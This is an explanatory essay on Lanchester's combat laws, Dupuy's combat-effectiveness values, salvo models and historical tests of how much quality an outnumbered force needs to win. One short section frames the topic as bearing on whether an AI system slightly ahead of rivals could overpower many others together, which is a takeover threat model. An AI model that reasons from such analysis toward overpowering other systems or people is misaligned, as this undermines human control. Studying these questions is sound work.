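# Quality against numbers in battle: how large an edge lets an outnumbered force win, and what this says about rival AI systems

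## What does it mean for quality to beat numbers?

Smaller armies sometimes defeat larger ones, and military analysts have tried for more than a century to work out how much better the smaller side has to be to win. They have used equations for how two forces wear each other down, records of past battles and, more recently, computer simulations.

One lopsided example comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. On February 26, an American cavalry troop of 9 tanks and 12 Bradleys (lighter armored vehicles with a cannon and missiles) ran into part of an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade in prepared positions near a map line called 73 Easting. Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) reports that the troop hit 37 tanks and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. *Battle of 73 Easting*, by the troop's commander, Captain H.R. McMaster, gives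 23 minutes and a somewhat lower count, and reports that the troop had no casualties. McMaster thought that surprise and the speed of the attack had made up for the enemy's greater numbers.

Few battles are as extreme as that one. The general question is how much better a force outnumbered two or three to one must be to have a fair chance.

### The basic measures

The *force ratio* is the strength of one side divided by the strength of the other, usually attacker over defender. If 9,000 soldiers attack 3,000, the force ratio is 3 to 1, which is the ratio a well-known planning guideline recommends for attackers, according to Military History Online's *Mastering the Correlation of Forces*. If 2,000 attack 4,000, the ratio is 0.5. Strength is harder to count than these examples suggest, because it can mean soldiers, tanks, or a weighted score for every weapon present, and because the total depends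 on where one draws the edge of the battlefield. Biddle concludes that the Coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theater of war as a whole, yet at 73 Easting the attackers were the smaller force. One could therefore cite the same war as a win for either the larger or the smaller force.

*Posture* is whether a force is attacking or defending, and how well it has prepared its position. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy treated it as a multiplier on strength. A weaker force of strength *y*, defending with a posture factor *p*, has a fighting power of *p* × *y*, which may equal or exceed the attacker's strength. With a factor of 1.5, 1,000 defenders are an even match for 1,500 attackers. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017) quotes his range for the factor as about 1.3 to more than 3, depending on the terrain and how long the defender has had to prepare.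 An analyst who overlooks the defender's posture will overestimate the quality of its soldiers.

A force's *quality multiplier* against a given opponent is how many times better it fights than its numbers and weapons alone would predict. Suppose two groups of 100 soldiers fight each other with the same rifles on the same kind of ground. If the first group inflicts three casualties in the time the second inflicts two, the first group's multiplier is 1.5 and the second's is the reciprocal, about 0.67.

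The *required edge* is the quality multiplier at which an outnumbered force has an even chance of winning. In an invented example, forces outnumbered two to one lose most of their battles when their multiplier is 2, win half when it is 3, and win most when it is 4. The required edge at those odds is therefore 3. Lanchester's equations, an early mathematical theory of combat, imply that under aimed fire a force facing twice its numbers needs to be more than twice as good.

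The required edge is the one that gives an outnumbered force an even chance of winning, so a force with a smaller edge can still win occasionally. A single upset victory is therefore weak evidence of how large the required edge is.

The *loss exchange ratio* is one side's losses divided by the other's. For the whole engagement at 73 Easting, which involved three American cavalry troops, Biddle counts 113 Iraqi armored vehicles destroyed and one American vehicle lost to Iraqi fire, a ratio of 113 to 1. He attributes a second American loss to friendly fire, and including it lowers the ratio to about 57 to 1. When one side loses almost nothing, a single vehicle can halve the ratio, so extreme loss exchange ratios are less reliable than their size suggests.

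An outnumbered force can have a favorable loss exchange ratio and still lose through *attrition*, the wearing down of a force by losses over time. If 100 soldiers fight 300 to the end and inflict two losses for every one they suffer, all 100 are lost and 100 enemies remain. To outlast the larger side, they must inflict more than three losses for every one they suffer. Real units usually retreat or surrender long before the last soldier falls, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide to which side will hold the battlefield.

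Dupuy's formula for combat power puts several of these quantities together. Christopher Lawrence (2017), in *Combat Power vs Combat Power*, gives it as

P = S × V × CEV

where P is combat power, S is force strength including the effects of weapons, and V covers circumstances such as terrain, weather and posture. CEV, the combat effectiveness value, is Dupuy's version of the quality multiplier. Nobody can read a CEV off an army in barracks. Analysts get it by running the formula backward from a battle whose result they know, a procedure that Hartley, Posen and colleagues (1991), in *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*, describe in a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

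In a made-up example, attackers with a strength of 1,000 and no help from circumstances meet defenders with a strength of 1,500 and a posture factor of 1.4. Before any allowance for quality, the defenders' power is 1,500 × 1.4 = 2,100. If the fight ends in a draw, the attackers need a quality multiplier of 2.1 for the formula to balance. This multiplier covers every part of the result not due to strength or circumstances, so it also includes luck and any mistakes in counting the troops or scoring the terrain.

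### Better weapons, better people, better use of both

When people say that one army is better than another, they may mean that it has better weapons, or that its people have better training, experience, morale and leaders. For weapons, Hartley and colleagues give the example of the English longbow at Crécy, where archers beat a larger number of French heavy cavalry. An example of better people is the American crews at 73 Easting, who hit their targets with 182 of 215 shots. By Biddle's account, that was better than the standard for their vehicles on a peacetime proving ground.

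An army can also make better use of the people and weapons it has. In *Military Power*, Biddle (2006) calls this force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics by which armies use their equipment in the field. If two equally brave crews have identical tanks, the crew that digs its tank in below ground level is much harder to kill than the crew that parks behind a heap of loose sand.

These categories overlap, and analysts divide them differently. Dupuy counts weapons as part of strength, so his CEV excludes them and combines people and use. An expert panel convened by Hartley and colleagues listed manpower quality, leadership, training and readiness as sources of relative effectiveness, but also doctrine, which is a matter of use, and the condition of the society behind the army. Biddle sorts theories of victory into those based on numbers, technology and force employment. The Dupuy Institute's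 *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes his last group as including skill, experience, morale and leadership as well as tactics, which is much broader than the definition in his book.

Whether a quality multiplier includes the effect of weapons matters to anyone who wants to reuse the figure. Suppose a force beats an enemy twice its size, and half of its advantage came from a gun that outranged the enemy's. A method that scores weapons separately will give the force a modest quality multiplier, while one that counts only soldiers will give it a large one. Both figures may be correct, but only the first is a quality multiplier in the strict sense, which excludes weapons.

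It is also hard to tell afterward which kind of quality led to a victory. The Dupuy Institute describes a dispute over the Gulf War between "technocrats", who credited aircraft, guided missiles and electronics, and a smaller group of "humanist" theorists, who gave most of the credit to the training, skill and dedication of the Coalition's troops. Both groups thought the war had proved them right. The Coalition had both better weapons and better soldiers, so the result alone could not show which mattered more.

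### Winning a battle, winning a campaign, winning cheaply

"Winning" is as ambiguous as "better", because sources measure it over fights of different sizes. Hartley and colleagues follow Dupuy in using *engagement* for a fight that lasts one to five days between units ranging from a company (about a hundred soldiers) to a division (often more than ten thousand). They use *battle* for several engagements together, which may go on for weeks. Biddle's unit in *Military Power* is the *operation*, a series of connected battles that follow from a single plan, such as the German drive through France to the Channel in 1940. A campaign is at least that large, and a long war contains many.

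Success at one level of war may not carry over to the next. Hartley and colleagues point out that the German army often fought outnumbered and won in the two world wars, but Germany still lost both wars because it lacked resources or had too many enemies.

Whether winning engagements leads to winning a campaign depends largely on losses. If a force of 1,000 wins three engagements in a row but loses 300 soldiers in each, it has 100 left and is finished unless replacements arrive. If it had lost 30 in each, it would have 910 left and could continue the campaign.

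For this reason Biddle judges military capability by three separate standards: how much of the enemy a force can destroy without being destroyed itself, how much ground it can seize and keep, and how long it needs. He notes that these goals often conflict. One government can bomb for months to spare its ground troops, while another can invade at once and accept more dead for a shorter war. Which army performed better depends on what their governments wanted.

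The best-known figures on quality and numbers do not all measure the same kind of success:

- Dupuy's CEV usually describes an engagement. The Dupuy Institute's *Validating A Combat Model (Part III)* (2019) explains that the score combines how far a force accomplished its mission, how far it advanced and how effectively it inflicted casualties. Two forces could in principle earn the same score, one by taking its objective at a heavy price and the other by falling back slowly while it made the attacker pay.
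- Biddle's work on the Gulf War is about cost. The Coalition's victory is not the puzzle in *Victory Misunderstood*. The puzzle is that the Coalition lost fewer than one soldier killed for every 3,000 it sent.
- A loss exchange ratio also concerns cost, and gives no information about who held the ground at the end.

None of these measures shows how large an edge a country needs to win a war. A CEV of 2 would not show that a country could expect to defeat another with an army twice the size, because the outcome of a war depends on replacements, production, allies and how long both sides are willing to keep fighting.

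### Why a multiplier needs an opponent

Calling an army "twice as good" means little without naming the army it is compared with. Hartley and colleagues define the CEV as the quality of one side's troops divided by the quality of the other's, and add that no empirical method exists for measuring either one alone. According to the Dupuy Institute, the US Army's 1954 field manual similarly treated combat power in general as something that exists only in relation to an opposing force, and that a commander could change by maneuver. Evensen, Halsør and Bentsen (2022) write in *Estimating Relative Combat Effectiveness Using Simulations* that combat effectiveness still has no precise and unambiguous definition.

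The milder version of this point is that each army has a fixed level of quality, but we can observe only the ratios between armies. If so, we should be able to multiply those ratios. If army A has a multiplier of 1.2 against B, and B has 1.5 against C, then A should have 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 against C, even if A and C have never fought. Hartley and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to compare American and Soviet troops by measuring each against the German army, which had fought both.

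In their data, the Germans scored above the Americans in the Second World War but below them in the engagements from the First. They suggested that the Germans of mid-1918 were dispirited after a failed offensive, while the Americans were fresh and eager. That is plausible, and it means that the standard of comparison had changed between the wars. They acknowledged the problem but set it aside, because they wanted only to find out whether the method was feasible.

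On the stronger version, chaining can fail even when no army's morale or training changes, because what a force can do depends on how its enemy fights. Biddle reports computer re-runs of 73 Easting in which the American force kept the same weapons and skill. It lost 2 vehicles against the Iraqis as they actually fought, but almost 50 against simulated Iraqis who had dug their tanks in properly and been warned of the attack.

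I think the ratio shrank both because the simulated Iraqis were better troops and because the American equipment became less useful. Its heat-sensing sights could find a tank on the surface from far away in a sandstorm, but not one hidden below ground.

A simulation is weaker evidence than a battle, but if the mechanism is real, a force's multiplier depends on how careful the enemy is. A multiplier measured against a careless enemy will overstate how the same force would do against a careful one.

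### Why people ask this about AI

People who study the future of AI disagree about whether an AI system slightly ahead of many others could overcome all of them together. Some argue from military history, which includes well-documented cases of small forces beating large ones and a long record of attempts to measure the advantage that let them win. The strength of this argument depends on what kinds of quality and victory the military figures describe, and on whether AI systems resemble armies in the ways that produced those figures.

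## How much quality should it take to offset numbers, in theory?

According to the standard mathematical theory of combat, a force outnumbered two to one must be twice as good as its enemy to offset the enemy's numbers in some kinds of fighting, and four times as good in others. The required edge depends mainly on whether every member of the larger force can aim at the smaller one at once.

### Where the equations came from

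The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published his version in October 1914 in a series of magazine articles on military aircraft, later reprinted as the book *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916). He wanted to explain why commanders care so much about concentrating their forces, and he thought the reason was their weapons. In a battle line armed with swords, one man usually fought one man and any extra soldiers had to wait behind, but with rifles, many men could shoot at one.

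Osipov derived the same equations in articles published in a Russian military journal in 1915, later translated into English as *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (Osipov 1995). His translators believe he had not seen Lanchester's work.

*The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) credits Lieutenant J.V. Chase of the US Navy with solving the equations before either of them, in 1902, for war games at the Naval War College. The navy kept Chase's paper secret until 1972.

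Osipov began with a table in which 1,000 riflemen face 800 who shoot equally well, and each man hits 0.04 enemies per unit of time. In the first interval the 1,000 lose 32 men and the 800 lose 40. That leaves 968 against 760, so the larger side loses only 30 in the next interval. After three intervals, 909 men face 683. The ratio between the sides has grown from 1.25 to 1.33, although nobody's shooting has improved, because the smaller side has fewer rifles left to fire back. If they fight until the smaller side is wiped out, 600 of the 1,000 survive.

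### Aimed fire and the square law

Call the two sides Blue and Red, and let B and R be the numbers each has left at a given moment. Let *b* be Blue's kill rate, the number of Red units that one Blue unit puts out of action per unit of time, and let *r* be Red's. If every unit is shooting at a live target, each side loses units at a rate equal to the enemy's numbers times the enemy's kill rate:

dB/dt = −rR

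dR/dt = −bB

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two forces change, and the minus signs mean both forces are shrinking. The square law follows in three steps, which *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) sets out in modern form.

1. Divide one equation by the other, which removes time: dB/dR = rR/(bB).
2. Multiply out, so that each side's numbers stand together: bB dB = rR dR.
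3. Add up these small changes from the start of the fight, when the numbers were B₀ and R₀, to any later moment: b(B₀² − B²) = r(R₀² − R²).

The fight is a draw if both sides reach zero together, which happens when

bB₀² = rR₀²

A force's fighting strength is therefore its kill rate times the square of its numbers. This is the *square law*, which Lanchester called the n-square law. To offset the enemy's numbers, the smaller force's kill-rate advantage, b/r, must equal the square of the odds, (R₀/B₀)². A force outnumbered two to one needs four times the enemy's kill rate, and one outnumbered three to one needs nine times.

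If 100 units fight 200 and have three times the enemy's kill rate, their strength is 3 × 100² = 30,000 against 200² = 40,000. They all die, and 100 of the enemy survive. A fourfold rate gives a draw. A fivefold rate gives them a strength of 50,000, which is 10,000 more than the enemy's, and √(10,000/5), or about 45, of them survive. Raising the kill rate from three to five times the enemy's therefore changes the result from complete defeat to a victory with almost half the force intact.

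Numbers count twice because a larger force deals out more fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Lanchester's example is a machine gunner who can do as much damage in a given time as 16 riflemen. Under the square law, it would take 250 such gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, not the 63 or so you would get by dividing 1,000 by 16. Each of the 250 gunners draws the fire that four riflemen would have shared, so he lasts a quarter as long on average and does only four times as much damage as a rifleman before he is hit.

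The law puts very small forces at an especially large disadvantage. If 10 soldiers in the open meet 1,000 equally good ones, the larger force loses about a twentieth of one man, according to the equations. Lanchester thought this sounded absurd at first but was essentially right, as long as the small force had no cover and the large one could use all its weapons against it.

### Duels, unaimed fire and the linear law

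If the larger force cannot gang up on the smaller, the quality needed to offset numbers grows only in proportion to the numerical disadvantage. Suppose soldiers fight one-on-one, with a fresh soldier stepping forward whenever one falls. The same number are fighting on each side however many are waiting, so losses depend only on how good the fighters are. A force whose members each kill two opponents before dying can hold off an enemy twice its size.

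Unaimed fire leads to the same rule by a different route. If gunners shell a patch of ground without seeing who is there, the number of people they hit depends on how many shells they fire and also on how many people are in the way. The equations become

dB/dt = −rRB

dR/dt = −bBR

where *r* and *b* are now kill rates per enemy present. Dividing one by the other cancels both B and R on the right, leaving dB/dR = r/b. Adding up the changes gives b(B₀ − B) = r(R₀ − R), and the condition for a draw is

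bB₀ = rR₀

This is the *linear law*, in which a force's strength is its kill rate times its numbers, rather than times the square of its numbers. The required edge equals the odds, so 100 units can draw with 200 if they are twice as effective. If they are four times as effective, which would only be enough for a draw under aimed fire, they win with 50 survivors. The law assumes that both forces occupy areas of fixed size, so a larger force is a denser target. If reinforcements spread out over new ground, they add fire without making their comrades easier to hit, and the linear law no longer applies.

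The two laws can give different winners for the same two forces. Lanchester imagined 100 machine gunners, each again worth 16 riflemen in rate of fire, against 1,200 men with rifles. At long range both sides can only fire at an area. The gunners' strength is 16 × 100 = 1,600 against 1,200, so they win. If the riflemen instead charge to close range, where each man can pick a target, and lose half their number on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 600² = 360,000 against 16 × 100² = 160,000 and win easily. Lanchester was surprised that a weapon as deadly as the machine gun could make it right for the riflemen to close in, almost regardless of losses. The outnumbered gunners should try to stay at long range.

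### What the square law takes for granted

The aimed-fire equations assume that

- every unit on both sides is in action from the start
- a unit knows when it has disabled its target and shifts its fire at once
- kill rates stay constant
- no reinforcements arrive
- nobody retreats or surrenders.

Breaking any of these assumptions can change the required edge a good deal.

Atkinson and colleagues describe a battle in the 1982 Lebanon war in which most of the larger force could not fight. An Israeli battalion of 30 tanks was driving in single file along a narrow mountain road when it met about 6 Syrian tanks at the village of Ein-A-Tinna. Only the leading Israeli tank could fire. The Syrians hit it, then hit the second and third tanks as each took its place, and the battalion commander withdrew. With equally good tanks in open country, the aimed-fire equations predict that 30 would destroy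 6 and lose less than one. If the 30 can fight only one at a time while all 6 fire back, the same equations predict that they would lose 18 tanks while destroying the 6. A good position can therefore replace much of the quality advantage that an outnumbered force would otherwise need.

Fire does not always shift at once, either, because gunners often cannot tell whether a distant target is still alive, and they waste ammunition on wrecks. Atkinson and colleagues calculate that if only one side has this problem, it needs twice the kill rate it would otherwise need, or about 40 percent more units. If the 200 in the earlier example are the ones shooting at wrecks, the 100 need only a twofold edge to draw. The square law, rather than the linear law, still applies when only one side targets poorly.

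Kill rates change during a battle as the range, the light and the soldiers' nerves change. Hughes points out that in ground combat, fire often works by forcing the enemy to take cover rather than by killing them. Soldiers lying flat hit very little, so a force that fires first may lower the enemy's kill rate before losses have much effect. The equations leave this out.

Retreat may matter most, because a difference in willingness to take losses can outweigh a large difference in kill rate. Osipov guessed that a side gives up after losing about 20 percent of its troops. If both sides leave at the same percentage, the 100 still need 4 times the enemy's kill rate for a draw. If the 200 leave after losing 40 and the 100 fight to the end, the 100 need only 1.44 times the enemy's rate. If instead the 100 leave after losing 20 and the 200 fight to the end, the 100 need about 11 times the enemy's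 rate.

Reinforcements matter more over a whole war than in a single fight. The evidence is mixed at best on whether real battles come close enough to these conditions for the square law to hold. Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air combat does not follow it.

### When the larger force is divided

Under the square law, an outnumbered force does better if it can fight the enemy in pieces. If the 200 arrive as two groups of 100, one after the other, the original 100 need only a twofold kill rate to draw with them. In the first fight their strength is 2 × 100² = 20,000 against 10,000. They win with about 71 survivors, whose strength is 2 × 71², or roughly 10,000, which is enough to draw with the second group.

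Splitting the larger force into *m* equal groups that fight one after another divides the required edge by *m*. Under aimed fire, a force outnumbered ten to one normally needs a hundredfold edge. If the larger force arrives in ten separate groups, each as big as the whole smaller force, a tenfold edge is enough. This matches the linear law, because the groups can't combine their fire against the smaller force.

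In Lanchester's own example, an army of 50,000 fights one of 40,000 and then one of 30,000, all equally well armed. The square of the larger army's size equals the sum of the squares of the other two (25 = 16 + 9, in units of a hundred million), so the two fights together are a draw. If the two smaller armies join before the battle, they have 70,000 men and almost twice the fighting strength of the army of 50,000.

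Neither example needs the enemy to be foolish, only slow to combine. At sea, an attacker could sometimes create the delay. In a plan he wrote just before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, the British admiral Horatio Nelson assumed that he would have 40 ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. In a straightforward fight the square law puts him well behind, with 1,600 against 2,116. He planned instead to send 32 ships against the rear half of the enemy line, while 8 kept the front half busy. Sailing ships could need hours to turn around and help, so for a time there would be two separate battles, each involving 23 enemy ships. The British strength is then 32² + 8² = 1,088 and the enemy's is 23² + 23² = 1,058. On paper, the plan turned a clear disadvantage into a slight advantage without making a single British ship or crew any better. (Both fleets were smaller on the day.)

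Lanchester calculated that a navy forced to keep its fleet in two equal halves, too far apart to help each other, would need about 40 percent more ships to be as safe as it was with the fleet together.

### Deadlier, or harder to kill as well?

Under the square law, a force outnumbered N to one needs units that kill N² times as fast to match its enemy, if both sides' units are equally hard to kill. Better units are often harder to kill too, through armor, concealment or skill, and this counts just as much as killing faster.

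Suppose that ordinary units kill one another at a rate of 1. A superior unit that is *k* times as lethal kills at a rate of *k*. If it is also *k* times as hard to kill, each ordinary unit kills it at a rate of 1/*k*. The ratio of the two rates is k ÷ (1/k) = k², which under the square law offsets being outnumbered *k* to one. A tank with three times the firepower and three times the toughness of its opponents can therefore fight three of them at once on even terms, or nine if they come one at a time.

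Chase had already reached this conclusion in 1902. He asked whether a navy should use its steel for one large ship or two small ones, and found that the large ship must be twice as strong in both attack and defense to match the pair. He doubted that designers could achieve this. A ship of twice the tonnage could carry twice the guns, but it was easier to hit, and he did not think it would be twice as well protected against underwater attack.

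The quality multiplier, defined earlier from the casualties that equal numbers inflict on each other, already combines both effects. A unit that is three times as lethal and three times as hard to kill has a multiplier of 9. That is the edge required at three-to-one odds, so a threefold improvement in each of the two abilities may be enough. A force described as "three times as good" could therefore have a multiplier of 3 or 9, depending on whether the phrase refers to the multiplier or to each ability.

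### One against ten

Lanchester warned that his law rests on averages and does not hold strictly when the numbers are small. In his equations a force wears away smoothly, but a single unit is either alive or dead. A probability model works better for a fight between one strong unit and ten weak ones.

Suppose that one hit kills any unit, and that the time to the next kill is random, with the same chance of a kill in each moment however long the fight has lasted. The strong unit kills at *k* times the rate at which any one weak unit would kill it. While *n* weak units are alive, the strong unit's rate is *k* and their combined rate is *n*, so the chance that the strong unit scores next is k/(k + n). To win, it must score first ten times in a row, as *n* falls from 10 to 1:

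P(win) = k/(k+10) × k/(k+9) × … × k/(k+1)

With k = 10 and ten opponents at once, the chance of beating the first is 10/20, the second 10/19, and so on up to 10/11 for the last. Although none of these chances is worse than even, the chance of beating all ten is only about 1.5 percent. Against the same opponents one at a time, the chance is 10/11 in each fight and about 39 percent for all ten.

| Ratio of kill rates (*k*) | Chance of beating ten at once | Chance of beating ten one at a time |
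|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 39% |
| 20 | 9% | 61% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 59% | 91% |
| 200 | 76% | 95% |

A lone unit needs an edge of about 76 against ten opponents at once and about 14 against ten in turn, compared with 100 and 10 in the smooth equations. It needs less than 100 in the simultaneous fight because it shoots at full power until it dies, whereas in the equations it weakens gradually. It needs more than 10 in the one-at-a-time fight because most runs end before the tenth kill. With k = 10 and an endless supply of opponents, the unit would kill ten on average before dying, but a few very long runs pull that average up.

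The strong unit can reach a ratio of 76 by being about 8.7 times as lethal and 8.7 times as hard to kill. Even at a ratio of 200, it has almost a one in four chance of losing to ten opponents at once. The danger is greatest at the start, when all ten are firing, so removing a few of them before the shooting begins helps the lone unit a great deal.

### Missiles and the value of striking first

Lanchester's equations describe fire that arrives as a steady stream of bullets or shells. Modern warships fight mostly with guided missiles, which arrive a few at a time. A few hits can put a ship out of action, but the defender can shoot missiles down, which is hardly practical with bullets. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed the *salvo model* for this kind of fighting. Armstrong (2005) added chance to it in *A stochastic salvo model for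 naval surface combat*. Wills (2022) calls the salvo model a standard method of understanding cruise missile combat.

The model works in single exchanges. Suppose that each Blue ship fires *m* accurate missiles, each Red ship can shoot down *d* of them, and *h* hits put a Red ship out of action. With B Blue ships and R Red ships,

Red ships lost = (mB − dR) / h

and a matching equation gives Blue's losses. The result cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of ships present. Hughes assumes that the attacker spreads its missiles evenly and that the defense stops every missile until it runs out of capacity, after which everything gets through.

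Under that last assumption, defenses stop every missile up to a fixed number and none beyond it. Suppose four Red ships each fire three missiles at two Blue ships, and two hits disable a Blue ship. If each Blue ship can shoot down four missiles, 4 of the 12 get through and Blue loses both ships. If each can shoot down five, Blue loses one ship, and if each can shoot down six, it loses none. Blue is outnumbered two to one, but improving its defenses by half saves its whole fleet. The gain is fragile, because a fifth Red ship would add three missiles that Blue could not stop. Hughes calls such situations unstable and found that the instability is worst when firepower is large compared with the number of hits a fleet can absorb.

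Timing matters just as much. In the Pacific in 1942, Hughes estimates, the aircraft from one carrier could put about one enemy carrier out of action. He considers three carriers against two:

- If the three strike first, they disable both enemy carriers and lose nothing.
- If the two strike first, they leave only one of the three. It can disable one opponent in reply, but the other survives to finish it off.
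- If both sides strike at the same moment, the two are lost and one of the three remains.

Under the steady-fire equations, the side with three carriers would win, losing about three quarters of one. When strikes come in pulses, the smaller side can win without better ships or crews, provided it finds the enemy first. Galvin (1991), in *Punching Combat's Equations*, concludes that this made scouting as important as shooting, and cites the American victory at Midway as the obvious example. In his view, battleships could not have won that way because they would have had to come within range of the enemy's guns and lose surprise.

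Missiles can push this further than carriers did, since one ship may carry enough of them to disable several others. In the salvo equation, a single ship that can land enough missile hits to disable ten undefended enemies beats all ten if it fires first. It needs only a large enough first salvo, rather than the ratio of 76 that a lone unit needed in a steady exchange of fire. Defenses quickly reduce this advantage, because the ten can pool their interceptors if they are close enough to protect one another. Galvin notes that decoys and jamming, by contrast, protect each ship about equally well however many others are nearby, so a shrinking fleet keeps their benefit.

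Without surprise, numbers regain much of their value. Hughes calculated that when both sides fire together, a fleet outnumbered two to one needs ships that each carry twice the striking power, stop twice as many missiles and survive twice as many hits to achieve an even exchange. He also tried many combinations of ship characteristics. Having more ships was the most consistent advantage, and none of firepower, defenses and toughness consistently helped more than the other two.

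## Do real battles follow the square law?

Most real battles do not follow the square law. In most historical records analysts have tested, the larger side gained less from its numbers than the law predicts, and it often lost more soldiers than the smaller side. This does not prove that numbers matter little, because armies choose which battles to fight, and a weak force facing bad odds usually avoids battle.

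### Iwo Jima

The first well-known test supported the law. In 1954 J.H. Engel applied it to the American invasion of the Japanese-held island of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) describes Engel's method and repeats it with modern computing. The Americans began with 54,000 troops, added 19,000 in the first week and recorded their casualties every day. Engel had only two figures for the Japanese, 21,500 troops at the start and roughly zero at the end, 36 days later.

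He divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American troop numbers, which gave 0.0106 Japanese put out of action per American per day. He then used the square law to estimate how many Japanese were left on each day, and from this calculated that each Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day. The curve of American strength he drew from these two rates was close to the real one.

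The Japanese kill rate was about five times the American one, because of their bunkers and caves as well as their skill. If all 73,000 Americans had been there from the start, the Japanese would have needed a kill rate about 11.5 times the American one to match them under the square law.

Johnson (1989), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, reviews the objections to Engel's work. Engel judged the match by eye, and he tested the law on the same data he had used to set the kill rates. Rates chosen to fit the data will tend to give a decent match even if the law is wrong. A harder test would have been to set the rates from the first two weeks and predict the rest.

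Stymfal found that other laws also match the data. He scored each by R², the share of the variation in American troop numbers that it accounts for. The square law scored 0.994 and the linear law 0.903. The *logarithmic law*, under which a side's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's, scored 0.941. A wide range of formulas between these laws scored above 0.99. Nobody has daily Japanese figures, so he could fit each formula using whatever Japanese troop numbers between the first day and the last gave the best match.

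The defenders' estimated quality multiplier also depends on which law the analyst assumes. In Stymfal's square-law fit of the battle, the Japanese kill rate is five times the American one, but in his linear-law fit the two are almost equal.

### Comparing many battles

Another approach is to compare the totals from many battles. Daniel Willard did this in 1962 for land battles fought between 1618 and 1905. He looked at how the ratio of the two sides' losses changed with the ratio of their numbers, using the equation

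log(n_c / m_c) = log E + *g* × log(m₀ / n₀)

Here n₀ and m₀ are the starting sizes of the two armies, n_c and m_c are their casualties, and E stands for their relative effectiveness. The exponent *g* shows which law the battles follow. Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 2,000 equally good ones, and the smaller force has lost 100 so far:

- If *g* is 1, the larger force has lost about 50, as the square law predicts.
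- If *g* is 0, it has also lost 100, as the linear law predicts.
- If *g* is −1, it has lost 200, as the logarithmic law predicts. Both sides have then lost 10 percent.

(Some accounts, including Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, give 0 as the square law and 1 as the linear law. That is the wrong way around for this equation.)

Willard reasoned that a large battle is a collection of small fights, some following the square law and others the linear law, so *g* should lie between 0 and 1. But he got values from −0.27 to −0.87, depending on how he grouped the battles, and most were around −0.5. With *g* at −0.5, a force that loses 100 soldiers to an enemy twice its size inflicts about 141 losses. Neither law can produce that result between equally good forces. Willard remarked that if Lanchester's equations were valid, his values seemed to mean that troops become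 deadlier as they suffer casualties. He concluded that the equations did not suit large battles. In 1964, Robert Helmbold got a similar value of −0.37 from 92 battles, according to Johnson.

Janice Fain suspected that Willard's battles fit the square law poorly because they were long, and armies in a long battle spend much of it not fighting. She chose 60 engagements from the Italian campaigns of 1943 and 1944, most of which lasted two or three days, and expected a better fit. But her *g* was −0.594, close to Willard's typical value, and the force ratio accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in the loss ratio.

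Fain then replaced headcount with a combat power ratio from Dupuy's research organization, which allowed for weapons, terrain, posture and sometimes morale and leadership. This raised *g* to 0.466, about halfway between the linear and square laws. Numbers may therefore matter more than the raw totals suggest, once an analyst allows for other differences between the armies. The evidence is weak, though, because the new ratio still accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation, and Dupuy's group had already used the same 60 engagements to test its scoring method. If the group had adjusted its scores to fit these battles, some improvement was guaranteed.

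Fain also sorted the engagements by how well prepared the defenders' positions were. When the defenders held fortified positions, their kill rate was almost three times the attackers'. The attackers' losses in these engagements seemed to follow the square law and the defenders' losses the linear law, perhaps because the defenders could see their targets while the attackers knew only roughly where to shoot. The pattern seemed to reverse when positions were less well prepared. Fain called these conclusions very tentative.

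### Does the law work for short fights?

Defenders of the square law can reply that Lanchester described fights in which everyone shoots at an enemy they can see. A battle lasting days also includes marching, waiting and shelling, so its total losses are a poor test of the law.

Some evidence supports Lanchester's equations. Herbert Weiss studied the American Civil War in 1966 and found that in small battles, the side with more troops tended to have relatively light losses, as the square law predicts. In battles involving more than 15,000 troops, a side's losses tended to rise with its own size, regardless of the enemy's size. Weiss suggested that as an army grows, it becomes an easier target, but its firepower doesn't grow as fast as its size. Fain also cites a study of Korean War battles that predicted casualties during combat to within 13 percent, as long as the simulated units followed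 the real units' tactics. But the method forced the predictions to match at the beginning and end of each battle, so this result has the same weakness as Engel's.

Mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center in California come close to the conditions Lanchester had in mind. Battalions fight a resident opposing force with lasers instead of ammunition. Crews can often see their targets, and sensors register each kill at once. Johnson, an army major, analyzed 157 of these battles from 1987 and 1988 and found a *g* of −0.91. The force ratio accounted for 48 percent of the variation in the loss ratio. A force outnumbered two to one typically lost about half as many vehicles as its opponent, so both sides lost about the same percentage.

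Johnson mainly blames suppression, the effect Hughes pointed to, in which fire forces soldiers to take cover. He also blames poor control over who shoots at what. Another possible reason is that Johnson pooled attacks and defenses. If the larger side usually attacked, his result partly measures the disadvantage of attacking rather than the effect of numbers.

The defense of the law is therefore only partly convincing. It can explain why *g* falls short of 1 in a large battle, but not why *g* is negative, since a mixture of square-law and linear-law fights should give a value between 0 and 1, as Willard expected. The mock battles in the desert also had a lower *g* than the historical ones, although they were closer to the fights that Lanchester described. If the law holds only for minutes at a time, it is not enough on its own to calculate how large an edge wins a battle.

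### Kursk and the Ardennes

In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers gained access to daily figures for both sides in two huge Second World War operations, the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the Battle of Kursk in 1943, so they no longer had to guess one side's strength, as Engel had.

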